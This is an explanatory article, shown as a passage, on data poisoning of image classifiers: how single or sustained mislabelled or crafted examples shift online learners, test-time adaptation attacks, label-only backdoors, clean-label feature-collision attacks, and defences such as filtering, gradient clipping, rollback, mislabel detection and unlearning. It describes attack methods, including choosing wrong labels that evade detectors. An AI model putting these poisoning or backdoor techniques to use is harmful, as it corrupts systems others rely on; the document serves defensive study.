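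Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested how much an example's weight in the average matters. They trained a small network on 1,000 points in a square, where the label depended on whether exactly one of the two coordinates exceeded 0.5. They then added copies of a single mislabelled point until the copies made up a tenth of the data, and took one more training step. With the most harmful choice of point, accuracy fell almost to chance. One example in a batch of ten has the same weight. But they warn that such a simple two-class problem may exaggerate the effect, and they found no comparable one-step collapse on photographs.

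### How long the change lasts

Imagine two copies of the network, one of which has taken an extra step on the tabby. Both copies then receive the same clean updates. Let δ be the difference between their parameters in a direction where the average loss has curvature c. At each update, the slopes of the two copies differ by about cδ, so

$$\delta_{\text{new}} \approx (1 - \eta c)\,\delta_{\text{old}}$$

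With a curvature of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01, each clean update shrinks the difference by 0.1%. Half of it remains after about 693 updates and a tenth after about 2,300. Other directions can behave very differently at the same learning rate:

| Curvature | Shrinkage per update | Updates until half remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 693 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00001% | 6.9 million |

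The change to the weights is practically permanent in the directions where the loss is flattest. Training on clean data reverses a change only to the extent that it affects the loss on those data, so an error on an unusual kind of picture can persist until similar pictures arrive.

The calculation assumes plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, a network near a minimum, constant curvature, and clean updates that each follow the average gradient. A network that continues to train at a high rate may violate these assumptions badly, since even a one-bit difference grew during training in Summers and Dinneen's experiments. If the service stops updating, the change doesn't shrink.

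A flipped prediction can flip back long before the parameters recover. Suppose a dog photograph has a score margin of 0.0094 and one update lowers it by 0.0095. The prediction flips, then flips back after about 11 clean updates, when the first update's effect has shrunk by just over 1%. An attacker who needs the error to last has to push the photograph well past the decision boundary or keep sending examples.

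The learning rate may also fall over time, which affects how much each example matters. Wang and Chaudhuri trained linear classifiers on streams of 400 examples and let an attacker choose which ones to alter. When the rate was constant and only the final classifier mattered, the attacker did best by altering examples near the end. On the image data, the constant rate was 0.005 and the weight decay strength was 0.4, so weight decay shrank any earlier change by 0.2% per update. After 400 updates, weight decay alone would leave about 45% of that change.

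They also tried a rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the position in the stream. For the same gradient, the first step was 400 times as large as the last, and weight decay removed less than half of its effect by the end, so the best positions were now at the beginning. As a precaution, Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging the parameters of all versions from the second half of the stream. In a stream of 400, the last update would then have only a two-hundredth of its usual effect.

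### Steering a model with many small changes

Wang and Chaudhuri assumed a powerful attacker who knew the whole stream in advance, including its order, and could change many examples. In their analysis of which positions the attacker chose, one attack altered 40 of the 400 images, or 80 of the 400 emails in a spam dataset. No single update was decisive. Attacks that took the order into account did more damage than attacks designed for a fixed dataset, and more than simply reversing labels, except on a synthetic problem with two input dimensions. Attacking only the final classifier was easier than keeping the classifier inaccurate throughout the stream.

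*Attacks on Online Learners* calculates how strong a sustained attack on labels has to be. In this model, a teacher supplies the correct labels, a student learns from them one batch at a time, and an attacker intercepts each batch. The attacker replaces a correct label y with

$$y(1 - a) + y^{*} a$$

where y* is the label he wants the student to learn. At a = 0 the label is unchanged and at a = 1 it is entirely the attacker's. Larger changes cost him more, by an amount proportional to Ca². The attack strength is 1/C.

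For a linear student and very large batches, the attacker's best long-run choice is a = 1/(C + 1). If the attacker wants every label reversed, y* is −y and the student learns from y(1 − 2a). When a is below one half, these labels are smaller in magnitude than the originals but have the same sign, so the student still classifies everything correctly. When a is above one half, every sign reverses. Since a = 1/2 when C = 1, accuracy drops from 100% to zero at a critical strength of 1.

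For smaller batches, the formula for an attacker who thinks only one step ahead gives the strength at which the average student lies halfway between the teacher and the attacker's target:

| Labels under attack | Batch size | Strength needed |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1 | 0.33 |
| All, with the same a | 10 | 0.83 |
| All, with the same a | 100 | 0.98 |
| One | 100 | 33 |

In the first three rows, the attacker controls all the labels, and small batches are still more vulnerable. With one example per batch, the attacker can choose a different *a* for each example, but in a larger batch they must use the same value for all the examples. If they can choose *a* separately for every label, the strength needed is 0.33 whatever the batch size. Because of averaging, attacking one label among 99 clean ones requires 100 times the strength needed for one label alone, as the last row shows. In small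 batches, accuracy falls more gradually around these values because the student's parameters fluctuate.

Experiments on handwritten digits and on photographs of cats and dogs showed a similar collapse. For the photographs, only the last layer of a large network was trained. But these results describe the student's long-run behavior under a continuous attack, with streams of 100,000 batches. In the linear experiments, each update shrank earlier changes by about 2%, so half of the effect of one false label disappeared within 34 updates.

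Bouaziz and colleagues' main experiments also relied on continual poisoning. Researchers already knew that a participant could ruin a shared training process by sending it false gradients directly. Bouaziz and colleagues looked for images and labels that would produce similar gradients in an unaltered training program. At every step, the attacker computed a harmful gradient from the current parameters and their own sample of similar data, then adjusted the pixels of the poisoned images until those images produced a gradient close to it. An exact match may not exist, because a small colour image has only 3,072 adjustable values and a network usually has many more parameters.

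On CIFAR-10, three of four training runs diverged when crafted poison examples made up 1% of every batch, but the attacker could see the current parameters and supply new poison at each step. The attack was weaker when the images had to stay close to real photographs. It also did not ruin networks trained with Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales the gradient. Their best validation accuracy was 66.3% with 1% poison and 67.1% without.

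### One harmful step after a long preparation

An attacker can also prepare a network so that one later update does most of the damage. To a first approximation, a step on a batch S changes the loss on other data V by

$$-\eta\; \nabla L_V(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_S(\theta)$$

The gradients from two batches of photographs normally point in roughly similar directions, so learning from one batch also helps with the other. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) designed a preparatory phase that moves the parameters to where the gradients point in opposing directions. Part of each poisoned batch's gradient resembles that of clean data, which keeps accuracy up, and the rest makes the dot product of the two gradients more negative. Training on the final batch, called the trigger batch, then raises the loss on everything else.

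They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 updates with batches of 100, then let the attacker make small changes to the images in the stream. These were some of the results:

| Preparation | Images in the trigger batch | Accuracy before the last step | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Altered | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| Poisoned batches | Unaltered | 78.4% | 70.2% |
| Poisoned batches | Altered | 81.3% | 69.4% |

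The largest average drop was about 12 percentage points, or about six when the attacker could alter only ten images in each batch of 100. Even an unaltered trigger batch did more harm after preparation than an altered one did without preparation.

The paper's best-known result is much larger, a fall in accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66% in one step, but it comes from a simulation of federated learning. The attacker changed the participants' gradients directly and didn't have to find images that produced them. The attacker prepared the model with 1,000 updates, each based on 100 examples, and then a clean batch triggered the fall. When the attacker also poisoned the trigger batch, 200 updates of preparation were enough to bring accuracy down to 34%. Neither version tests the effect of one image, because the final step used a whole batch and had such a large effect only because the attacker had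 controlled many updates before it.

### Models that adapt to inputs without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a classifier after deployment using new, unlabeled inputs. It helps when these inputs differ from the training data, for example because a camera lens is dirty. Without labels, the method needs another way to measure error. In one form, test-time training, the network has a second output that predicts whether a picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The program rotates the picture itself, so it can check this prediction without a label. It uses the error to update the layers that the two outputs share, then classifies the picture.

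In *Lethean Attack*, Perry (2020) turned ordinary CIFAR-10 training images sideways or upside down and submitted them to the program one at a time. The program treated every image as upright, so the network unlearned how to detect orientation. The classifier used the same layers, so it lost accuracy too. Each image caused one update with a learning rate of 0.001. After about 1,000 images, accuracy had fallen from 90.2% to about 10%, no better than guessing. Images of random pixels had almost no effect.

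Perry reports that a few dozen images were enough to do serious damage, but he measured accuracy only every 50 images, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of the first one. The attacker's only preparation was turning the pictures. No single update was decisive, but harm could accumulate because the program saved the changed parameters after each image.

Other methods adapt to a whole batch at once, which lets an attacker influence other users' predictions more directly. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract each feature's average over the batch and divide by its spread. One user's picture can therefore affect the scores for another user's picture before any parameter changes. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), which studies attacks on models that adapt separately for each participant in a federated system, describes earlier work in which a few malicious inputs in a batch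 substantially reduced accuracy.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) introduces a less conspicuous attack. The attacker wants the model to misclassify only pictures that contain a chosen pattern, such as a patch stuck on an object. He cannot see or alter other users' pictures, but his own enter the same batch. He prepares them on his own computer with a copy of the original model and needs no earlier poisoned updates. At each stage of the preparation, he randomly divides his pictures into stand-ins for victims, harmless users and attackers. He adds the pattern to the stand-in victims and adjusts the pixels of the stand-in attackers, by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so that the model gives the victims the class he wants while its other predictions change little.

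The attack succeeded for 67% to 97% of the pictures with the pattern, depending on the dataset, the pattern and the adaptation method. Without an attack, at most 3.6% received the chosen class. The distribution of predicted classes stayed close to normal, so the owner would not see a surge in one class. The attacker submitted a group of pictures with each batch, and the main results don't show whether a single picture could do the same. The effect resembles a backdoor, but it requires the attacker's pictures to be in the same batch as the victims' pictures.

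Adapting a model to a new task with only a few labelled examples gives each example much more weight. With five examples per class, one wrong label affects a fifth of that class's examples. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) considers an attacker who knows both the data and the model and can change the inputs or labels of up to T of these examples, where T = 1 is the case of a single altered example.

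### Rejecting examples and limiting their effect

The simplest filter skips an example if the model gives its label a low probability. Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, set the threshold at 0.1. They tested the filter on a logistic regression model that learned handwritten digits in batches of 32, while an attacker supplied 10% of the stream and tried to make the model confuse sixes and nines. The attack raised the error between these digits from 12% to 25%, and the filter prevented the entire increase.

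The same filter would reject the tabby labelled truck, whose label has a probability of 0.001. It would also reject many correctly labelled examples that would be most useful for training, such as a hairless cat that the network classifies as a dog. The filter also hardly limits the size of an update. In logistic regression, an example whose label has a probability of 0.11 passes, but its gradient is still 89% as large as the greatest possible one for that input, and an attacker can look for examples that just pass.

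*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* compares filters for linear classifiers. Limiting the length of the input vector is a weak defense, because an attacker who can insert examples freely can still bring the model as close as he likes to a target model. Each time, getting ten times closer takes about the same number of additional examples. Having a trusted annotator assign the labels can make an attack impossible, but only if no correctly labelled input pushes the model in the direction the attacker needs.

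The slab defence, the most promising filter in that study, rejects an example that lies too far from the average of its own class, measured along the line between the two classes' average inputs. The service must calculate these averages from clean data. The filters worked best when the classes were already easy to separate.

Entropy filters, a common equivalent for inputs without labels, skip a picture when the model's probabilities are spread over many classes. The model made even more confident predictions on Nguyen and Nguyen's altered pictures than on ordinary ones, so these filters let them through. The attack still had a success rate of about 80% when the averages in batch normalisation were replaced with medians, which a few extreme values can't move far.

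Gradient clipping limits the damage from an example that passes the filter. The service sets a maximum length for the gradient and shortens any longer one to that length. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) gives the reasoning behind this defence. The gradients of poisoned data tend to be unusually long and to point against those of clean data. Clipping corrects the length but not the direction, and a prepared network needs only a short step in the wrong direction. Pang and colleagues' federated simulation shows the difference:

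| Maximum gradient length | Accuracy after an unprepared poisoned step | Accuracy after a prepared step |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 41.1% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 83.4% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

In the unprepared attack, the attacker multiplied the loss by 20 to lengthen the gradient. A limit of 1 eliminated this attack's effect but still allowed the prepared step to do considerable damage. Tighter limits also slowed learning from legitimate examples. Perry suggests also keeping each update's direction somewhat aligned with those of earlier updates. That might suit gradual changes in the inputs, but it would make it harder for the model to adapt to sudden ones.

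Running a slow learner alongside a fast one is another way to limit updates. Collinge and colleagues combined two classifiers with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.0001, and adjusted each one's share of the prediction according to its loss on 200 clean examples. The fast classifier's share was normally 92%, but it gradually fell to 8% during a sustained attack and recovered afterwards. This would help less if a single update were enough to make the fast classifier go wrong, because that classifier would still have most of the share at that point.

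Averaging successive versions of the parameters avoids that delay. It reduced the success rate of Nguyen and Nguyen's attack to about 13%. But when they blurred, cropped or flipped the attacker's pictures during preparation, the rate rose to about 41%, even though they hadn't designed the attack for this defence.

### Testing updates and restoring earlier versions

Pang and colleagues argue that a service which monitors accuracy will notice their attack too late, because the damage occurs in one step. This is true if the service uses the new parameters immediately. It could instead apply each update to a copy, test the copy on its 1,000 pictures and release it only if the results are acceptable. As with deletions, this would catch a collapse such as the fall from 82% to 28% but usually miss one flipped photograph. It would also miss the preparatory phase, which keeps accuracy within the normal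 range. Releasing updates in groups would reduce the amount of testing and make it harder for outsiders to infer the new data from changes in the model's outputs.

A failed test also doesn't identify the cause. In Pang and colleagues' federated attack the trigger batch was clean, so discarding it would leave the service with a network that another batch might break. If the service has kept earlier versions, it can apply the trigger batch to each of them and look for the first one the batch harms. It can then go back to a version before that one and repeat the later updates without the suspicious ones.

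Restoring the version saved before a known bad update, then repeating the later updates without it, is much more reliable than waiting for clean data to reverse its effect. A small model's versions take little storage. The photo service's 7,000 parameters take up 28 kilobytes at four bytes each, so a thousand versions need 28 megabytes. Repeating the updates also requires saving the examples, their order and every random choice.

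Neither precaution fits test-time adaptation well. The model adapts to a batch in order to classify that batch, so the service can't hold the update back for long without delaying the answers. It also can't measure accuracy on the new inputs without labels. Restoring the original parameters after every batch would stop Perry's attack from accumulating, but the model would also lose what it had learned from legitimate inputs. It would not reliably stop Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, in which the attacker's pictures influence the victims' predictions within a single batch.

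## One training example with a wrong label

An annotator at the photo service can't alter a picture or raise the learning rate, but can label a tabby as a truck with one click. The wrong label gives the tabby picture one of the largest gradients in the training set. Whether it also changes predictions for other pictures depends mostly on how many correctly labelled pictures resemble the tabby.

### Why the gradient is large and stays large

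The size of an online step depended on p_k − y_k, the slope of the loss with respect to the score of class k. The model gives the tabby a probability of 0.97 for cat and 0.001 for truck. Under the label cat, the slope is −0.03 for the cat score and close to zero for the others. Under the label truck, the slope is 0.97 for cat and −0.999 for truck. If the other eight classes share the remaining probability equally, the vector of slopes is about 44 times as long under the label truck as under the label cat. Relabelling moved the one-weight model twenty times as far as removal for the same reason.

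As training goes on, the gradients from the correctly labelled pictures shrink towards zero, while the gradient from the mislabelled tabby keeps most of its size. Even when the network gives cat and truck a probability of 0.5 each, the tabby's gradient is still half as large as it was at the start, so a network with enough parameters eventually fits the wrong label.

A large network can do this with little change elsewhere, because a small parameter shift hardly affects any score whose gradient is perpendicular to it. Let g be the gradient of the tabby's truck score minus its cat score. Let u be the part of g that is perpendicular to the gradients of all ten scores on all the other training pictures. Then the shift

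$$\Delta = \frac{m}{\|u\|^2}\, u$$

raises the tabby's truck score by m relative to its cat score and leaves the scores on the other training pictures alone. The tabby becomes a truck once m exceeds 6.9. On a new picture with gradient g′, the change is m(u · g′)/‖u‖², which is large only if that picture shares the tabby's peculiarities, as another photograph from the same series might.

This works only if u isn't zero, which generally requires more parameters than scores to protect. The photo service has about 100,000 scores to protect and only 7,000 parameters, so its network would have to change other pictures' scores or fail to fit the label. The CIFAR-10 network in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* has more than enough parameters, with 1.8 million for about 500,000 scores. Gradient descent doesn't calculate this shift and may fit the label less neatly, but networks do fit such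 labels. Mislabelled images were among those with memorisation values near 1 in Feldman and Zhang's experiments.

### Competing with correct labels

If the network can't tell certain pictures apart, it gives them all the same probabilities, and the average loss on the group is lowest when those probabilities match each label's share of the group. If one of 1,000 similar cats is labeled truck, the best probability for truck is 0.001, and the network still classifies all of them as cats. If one of three hairless cats is labeled truck, the best probability for truck is a third, so the network still predicts cat. But if the training set has only one hairless cat and it is labeled truck, no correctly labeled example offsets the error, and the network may classify other hairless cats as trucks.

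When the service trains from scratch, the network therefore learns a wrong label only if that label's effect outweighs the effect of the correct labels on similar pictures, or if the network learns to distinguish the mislabelled picture from them. Fine-tuning a finished network on the mislabelled example alone removes the opposing effect of the correct labels. In the online example, the 40 or so steps that make the network classify the tabby as a truck also reduce the gap between the cat and truck scores of the other cat, whose features are less similar, by about 3.45. The network then classifies that cat as a truck too, unless it originally considered cat more than about 31 times as likely as truck. In joint training, that cat's own label would have counteracted this change.

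Teaching a network the right label for a picture it confidently misclassifies involves the same calculation. *Learning to Unlearn* (2023) adjusts a trained 50-layer network to correctly classify a few pictures from ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that strong classifiers get wrong. A penalty on changing important weights, meant to protect the other predictions, made it difficult to correct larger numbers of photographs. In a separate test with repeated deletion requests, gradient ascent damaged other predictions more as the requests accumulated.

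### Wrong labels that the network already agrees with

Some wrong labels do much less damage. In *AMUN*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025) used adversarial inputs, which are pictures altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but which the network misclassifies. For each picture they wanted the network to unlearn, they searched for a nearby adversarial input by doubling the permitted alteration until the predicted class changed. They then fine-tuned the network on the altered picture, labelled with that wrong class.

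Suppose the network gives an altered picture of a tabby cat a probability of 0.55 for truck and 0.44 for cat. The label "truck" is wrong to a person but matches the network's prediction, so fine-tuning only has to make the network more confident. If the original picture is also in the data with the label "cat", the network has to fit different labels to two nearly identical pictures. It moves the decision boundary between them and becomes less confident about the original, much as if it had never trained on that picture. Because the two pictures are close together, most of this change stays in a small region of the input space.

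Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested this explanation on an 18-layer network and 5,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images. They fine-tuned the network only on the adversarially altered images, labeled with the classes it already predicted for them. The network remained fairly accurate, even though every label was wrong. Accuracy fell much further when they put the same wrong labels on the original images, gave the altered images other wrong labels, or replaced the alterations with random noise of the same size.

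The full unlearning method, which also trains on the original images, had a test accuracy of 91.7% without the rest of the training data and 93.5% with it. Retrained networks reached 94.3%. Training on the original images with random wrong labels, and without the rest of the data, gave 94.5%. But that network still correctly classified every image it was supposed to unlearn, so its updates were probably too weak to override what it had learned.

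The paper also has a theorem about unlearning one example with one gradient step:

$$\|\theta' - \theta_u\|^2 \le \|\theta_o - \theta_u\|^2 + \frac{2}{\beta}(L\delta - C)$$

Here θ_o, θ′ and θ_u are the parameters of the original, updated and retrained models, and δ is the size of the alteration. L limits how quickly the model's output can change with its input, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. C is larger when the altered picture also fools the retrained model. The step is guaranteed to bring the parameters closer to the retrained ones only if C exceeds Lδ, so small alterations are better. The proof assumes a convex loss, and the experiments all used large groups of images, so neither shows what one such label does to a network.

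An annotator can't alter pictures, but can choose a label that matches an existing mistake. If the network already classifies a hairless cat as a dog, training it on that picture with the label "dog" hardly changes the parameters. The wrong label still does harm, because the service loses an example that might have corrected the mistake.

### How many labels an attacker has to change

Label changes alone can plant a backdoor, as Jha, Hayase and Oh showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023). They first train networks on images that contain the chosen pattern and have the wrong label, and record the parameters after each step. Then they search for labels on the unaltered images that would produce similar steps. If a recorded step goes from θ_k to θ_{k+1}, and a step with the new labels goes from θ_k to φ_{k+1}, they minimise

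$$\frac{\|\theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k\|^2}$$

The search produces a probability for every class on every image. The attacker changes the labels of the images on which the probability of a wrong class exceeds that of the correct class by the most. The victim trains on the unaltered images with the resulting labels. The table shows the share of trucks that a 32-layer CIFAR-10 network then classified as deer when the pattern was present.

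| Labels changed, out of 50,000 | Faint waves over the image | Patches in the four corners | Three altered pixels | Accuracy without a pattern (waves attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.4% |
| 150 | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% | 92.3% |
| 300 | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% | 92.1% |
| 500 | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% | 90.7% |
| 1,500 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% | 89.9% |

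Relabelling randomly chosen trucks as deer took roughly ten times as many changes to produce a comparable backdoor. The search needs fewer because it finds images whose gradients reinforce each other. With the wave trigger, doubling the number of changed labels from 150 to 300 more than quadrupled the success rate, so the first label alone probably contributes less than a 150th of the 12.4% success rate at 150, though Jha and colleagues didn't test fewer than 150 changes.

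An attacker who wants to change only one prediction needs fewer labels. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, looked for the smallest set of labels that would do it in logistic regression. They use the influence formula to estimate how much relabelling each training example would change the predicted probability for a given test input. They then add up the estimates, starting with the most useful, until the total crosses the classification threshold. These are the average set sizes, together with the best results from the removal methods that they compared:

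| Data | Training examples | Labels to change | Examples to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 21,120 | 67 | 440 |
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 139 | 637 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 49 | 412 |

With a convex loss, for which the influence formula works best, the method found a set of training examples to relabel for 61% to 100% of test inputs, depending on the dataset and features. Retraining confirmed that the prediction flipped for only 39% to 87% of all test inputs. These results don't support the abstract's claim that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples can always flip a prediction.

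Yang and colleagues report predictions that flipped when one training label changed. They deliberately gave 1,000 of the hate-speech examples the wrong label, and the classifier trained on them mistook the sentence "We will never forget their heroism" for hate speech. Correcting the label of one training text, "TRUTH NO LIE.", fixed the prediction. Putting that wrong label back would make the classifier mistake the sentence for hate speech again. The prediction for a second sentence also depended on a single label. Both are selected cases, and the classifier's training data had 999 other wrong labels, which may have left these predictions close to the threshold.

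In another test, Yang and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels and looked at misclassified inputs. For film reviews, they estimated that changing an average of only 2.1 labels would flip a prediction, so by that estimate some predictions depended on just one or two. Accuracy had barely fallen at that level of noise, so an owner who watches only accuracy could miss how easily the next wrong label might flip a prediction.

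None of these studies reports a comparable one-label result for a neural network. Ilyas and colleagues needed 35 well-chosen labels to flip the predictions for half of their CIFAR-10 test images. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* reports an average accuracy loss of about ten percentage points, but from thousands of labels swapped at random between pairs of classes. The argument about label shares suggests that one label could be enough to flip the prediction for an unusual picture, but Summers and Dinneen's results mean that one flip after one retraining wouldn't prove it.

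### Finding wrong labels in the data

The service can search for the mislabelled tabby before it trains or afterwards. A common method flags examples with high loss. It works poorly on a network that has already fitted the wrong labels, since fitting them lowers their loss. Another method finds each picture's k nearest neighbours, measured by the network's features, and calculates the share with a different label:

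$$d(i) = \frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ nearest neighbours whose label differs from } y_i}{k}$$

Confident learning trains a model on part of the data, uses it to predict the classes of the rest, and flags examples that the model confidently assigns to a class other than their label. An example's own label cannot directly affect its prediction, because the model has not trained on that example.

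Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested these methods on 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels changed by Jha and colleagues' attack. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the attack targeted dogs and cats, neighbour disagreement scored 0.546 with features from the network trained on the wrong labels. It scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, and 0.995 with features from a network that had the same architecture as the first but was trained on clean labels. Training on the wrong labels had evidently moved the mislabelled dogs towards the cats in the first network's features. One wrong label would probably distort the features much less than 1,500 coordinated ones.

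High loss produced a huge number of false alarms. To catch 90% of the wrong labels, the service would have to delete 14,382 correctly labelled images in the attack on trucks and 29,393 in the attack on dogs. A method that compares each image with the average DINOv2 features of every class needed to delete only 69 and 2,082. A good ranking didn't guarantee a safe model, however. In the attack on dogs, each method below deleted the same number of images, 2,728, before the network was retrained:

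| Method, using DINOv2 features | Ranking quality | Backdoor success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Distance from class averages | 0.951 | 25.7% |

Comparison with class averages scored slightly worse on the ranking measure, which covers the whole list, but it put more of the wrong labels at the top, the only part that deletion affects.

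With one wrong label, false alarms are an even bigger problem. At a ranking quality of 0.967, an average of 330 correctly labelled pictures out of the service's 10,000 would rank as more suspicious than the wrong one. A tabby labelled truck is probably easier to find than the dogs in Dey and Islam's test, because few cats resemble trucks. But with 20 neighbours, neighbour disagreement has only 21 possible values. In the attack on trucks, 396 images tied for the highest value, and the method couldn't rank them against each other.

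The false alarms are likely to include rare examples with correct labels. A picture of a hairless cat may have 20 dogs as its nearest neighbours and a high loss, and a model that was not trained on it may confidently predict dog. All three methods would then flag it for the same reasons they would flag a dog mislabelled as a cat. The service should therefore have a second annotator check flagged pictures before it deletes them, since one may be its only example of a hairless cat.

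An attacker can also choose a wrong label that doesn't look suspicious. Dey and Islam counted the images that could be relabelled to match at least half of their neighbours. They found 265 dogs that could be relabelled as cats, but no trucks that could be relabelled as deer. Such a dog probably has a smaller gradient under its wrong label, because the network is less likely to be confident that it is a dog when so many of its neighbours are cats. The attacker therefore gives up some influence to avoid detection.

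Knowing the detection method also helps an attacker. When the attacker chose dogs that would pass the comparison with class averages, that method caught only 1.4% of the wrong labels, while neighbour disagreement caught 58.5%. Using both methods would make an attack harder, though Dey and Islam found that, beyond some point, catching more wrong labels did little to reduce the backdoor's success.

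### Repairing the network

If the service knows which label is wrong and what it should be, it can correct the data and retrain, or adjust the finished network. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* tested two such adjustments, along with ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected data. All three brought accuracy close to the original 87% when 2,500 labels were wrong, but not when 10,000 were, a fifth of the training set. The simpler adjustment and fine-tuning took about ten seconds, compared with over 15 minutes for retraining. A single wrong label should be easier to repair, but the experiment measured only average accuracy, which can't confirm that the effect of one mislabeled picture is gone.

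Developers often find only some of the wrong labels. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) treats repairing a model in this situation as a different task from deleting specified examples, because the developer wants to remove a behaviour and has only a sample of the data that caused it. Goel and colleagues built a benchmark for this task. In their label-only test on CIFAR-10, they labelled half the cat images as dogs and half the dog images as cats, 5,000 images in all. They then ran each repair method with 10% to 100% of the wrong labels identified.

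Retraining without the known bad examples improved accuracy on cats and dogs steadily as the developer found more of them, because each deletion lowered the share of cats with the wrong label. That share was half at first. Deleting 10% of the mislabelled cats lowers it to 47%, and deleting half of them lowers it to 33%. In the backdoor test, by contrast, all the images with the pattern had the attacker's label, so the ones that remained still agreed with each other. Retraining didn't help there until the developer had found at least 80% of them.

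Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the parameters that matter much more for the known bad examples than for the rest, had the opposite results. It removed the backdoor when the developer had found only 10% of the bad examples, but it did not reduce the confusion between cats and dogs. Goel and colleagues found that a few parameters stood out in the backdoored network, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many. The method also lowered accuracy on the other classes by 1.6 percentage points in the label-only test on CIFAR-10 and by 5.4 on CIFAR-100.

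When only one label is wrong, the developer has found either all the bad data or none of it, so partial repair isn't possible. A developer who has found the example can delete it or correct its label. Correcting the label is better if an annotator can tell what the picture shows, especially when the service has few similar pictures.

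## One training example designed by an attacker

A user who uploads pictures to the photo service can design every pixel, but an annotator chooses the label. Suppose the user wants the service to classify a particular photograph of a dog as a cat. If he could also choose the label, he could upload that photograph labelled "cat" and let the network memorise it. With an honest annotator, he needs a picture that looks like a cat to people, and training on it must make the network more likely to classify the dog as a cat.

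### Changing pixels by less than the rounding step

Koh and Liang tried a version of this in 2017 on Inception v3, a large image network with published parameters. They froze every layer except the last and retrained that layer to distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. This is equivalent to logistic regression on fixed features, a kind of model for which the influence formula works well.

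The influence formula for relabelling also covers a change in pixels. If δ is a small change to a training picture, its gradient changes by about Mδ, where M lists how fast each part of the gradient changes with each pixel. The loss on the target input t then changes by about

$$-\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla \ell(\hat\theta; t)^{\top} H^{-1} M \delta$$

This gives a slope for every pixel. The attacker moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the target's loss, retrains the last layer and recalculates the slopes. Koh and Liang ran 100 rounds of this for each target.

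The original classifier was right about 591 of 600 test photographs. When each of the 591 was targeted separately, altering one of the 1,800 training photographs flipped the prediction for 335 of them, or 57%. Altering two training photographs per target flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. Altering a single training photograph also flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 pictures of Koh's dog at once. That training photograph showed both a dog and a fish, and the classifier was less confident about it than about any other, so its gradient was already unusually large.

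The attack would be hard to carry out in practice. Koh and Liang kept the changes so small that every pixel still rounded to the same 8-bit value. The changes were invisible, but saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase them. The attacker also needs the rest of the training data to calculate H and retrain after each round. Koh and Liang expect the attack to get harder as the training set grows, because it shifts the model in a direction in which the existing examples vary little.

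### Matching the target's features

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, designed an attack that doesn't require the training data. The attacker needs only the target input and the frozen layers, which are often public. He starts with a base picture b from the class he wants, here a cat, and searches for the crafted picture

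$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta \|x - b\|^2$$

where f(x) is the list of features that the frozen layers extract from x. The search alternates between a step that brings the features closer to those of the target and a step that pulls the pixels back towards the base picture. The result looks like a cat but has almost the same features as the dog photograph.

The annotator labels it "cat", correctly. The network would have called it a dog, so training has to move the decision boundary until the crafted picture is on the cat side. Let s(x) be the cat score minus the dog score, which is a weighted sum of the features with weights w, plus a constant. If the crafted picture ends up with s(p) = m, then

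$$s(t) \ge m - \|w\|\,\|f(p) - f(t)\|$$

The classifier therefore labels the dog photograph a cat whenever the photograph's features are closer than m/‖w‖ to those of the crafted picture. The photograph isn't in the training data, so its own label can't prevent this, but the labels of similar dogs in the training data can.

Shafahi and colleagues repeated the dog-and-fish experiment with 1,099 test photographs as targets, each with its own crafted picture, and succeeded every time. The median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%. Overall accuracy started at 99.5% and fell by 0.2 percentage points on average, never by more than 0.4. The attack also succeeded every time when no pixel could change by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change large enough to survive in an ordinary image file.

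One picture was enough because the last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit the crafted picture along with all the others. The resulting weight vector pointed an average of 23 degrees away from the one trained on clean data. Some of that difference may come from the random starting weights in each run, but randomness can't explain why all 1,099 attacks succeeded.

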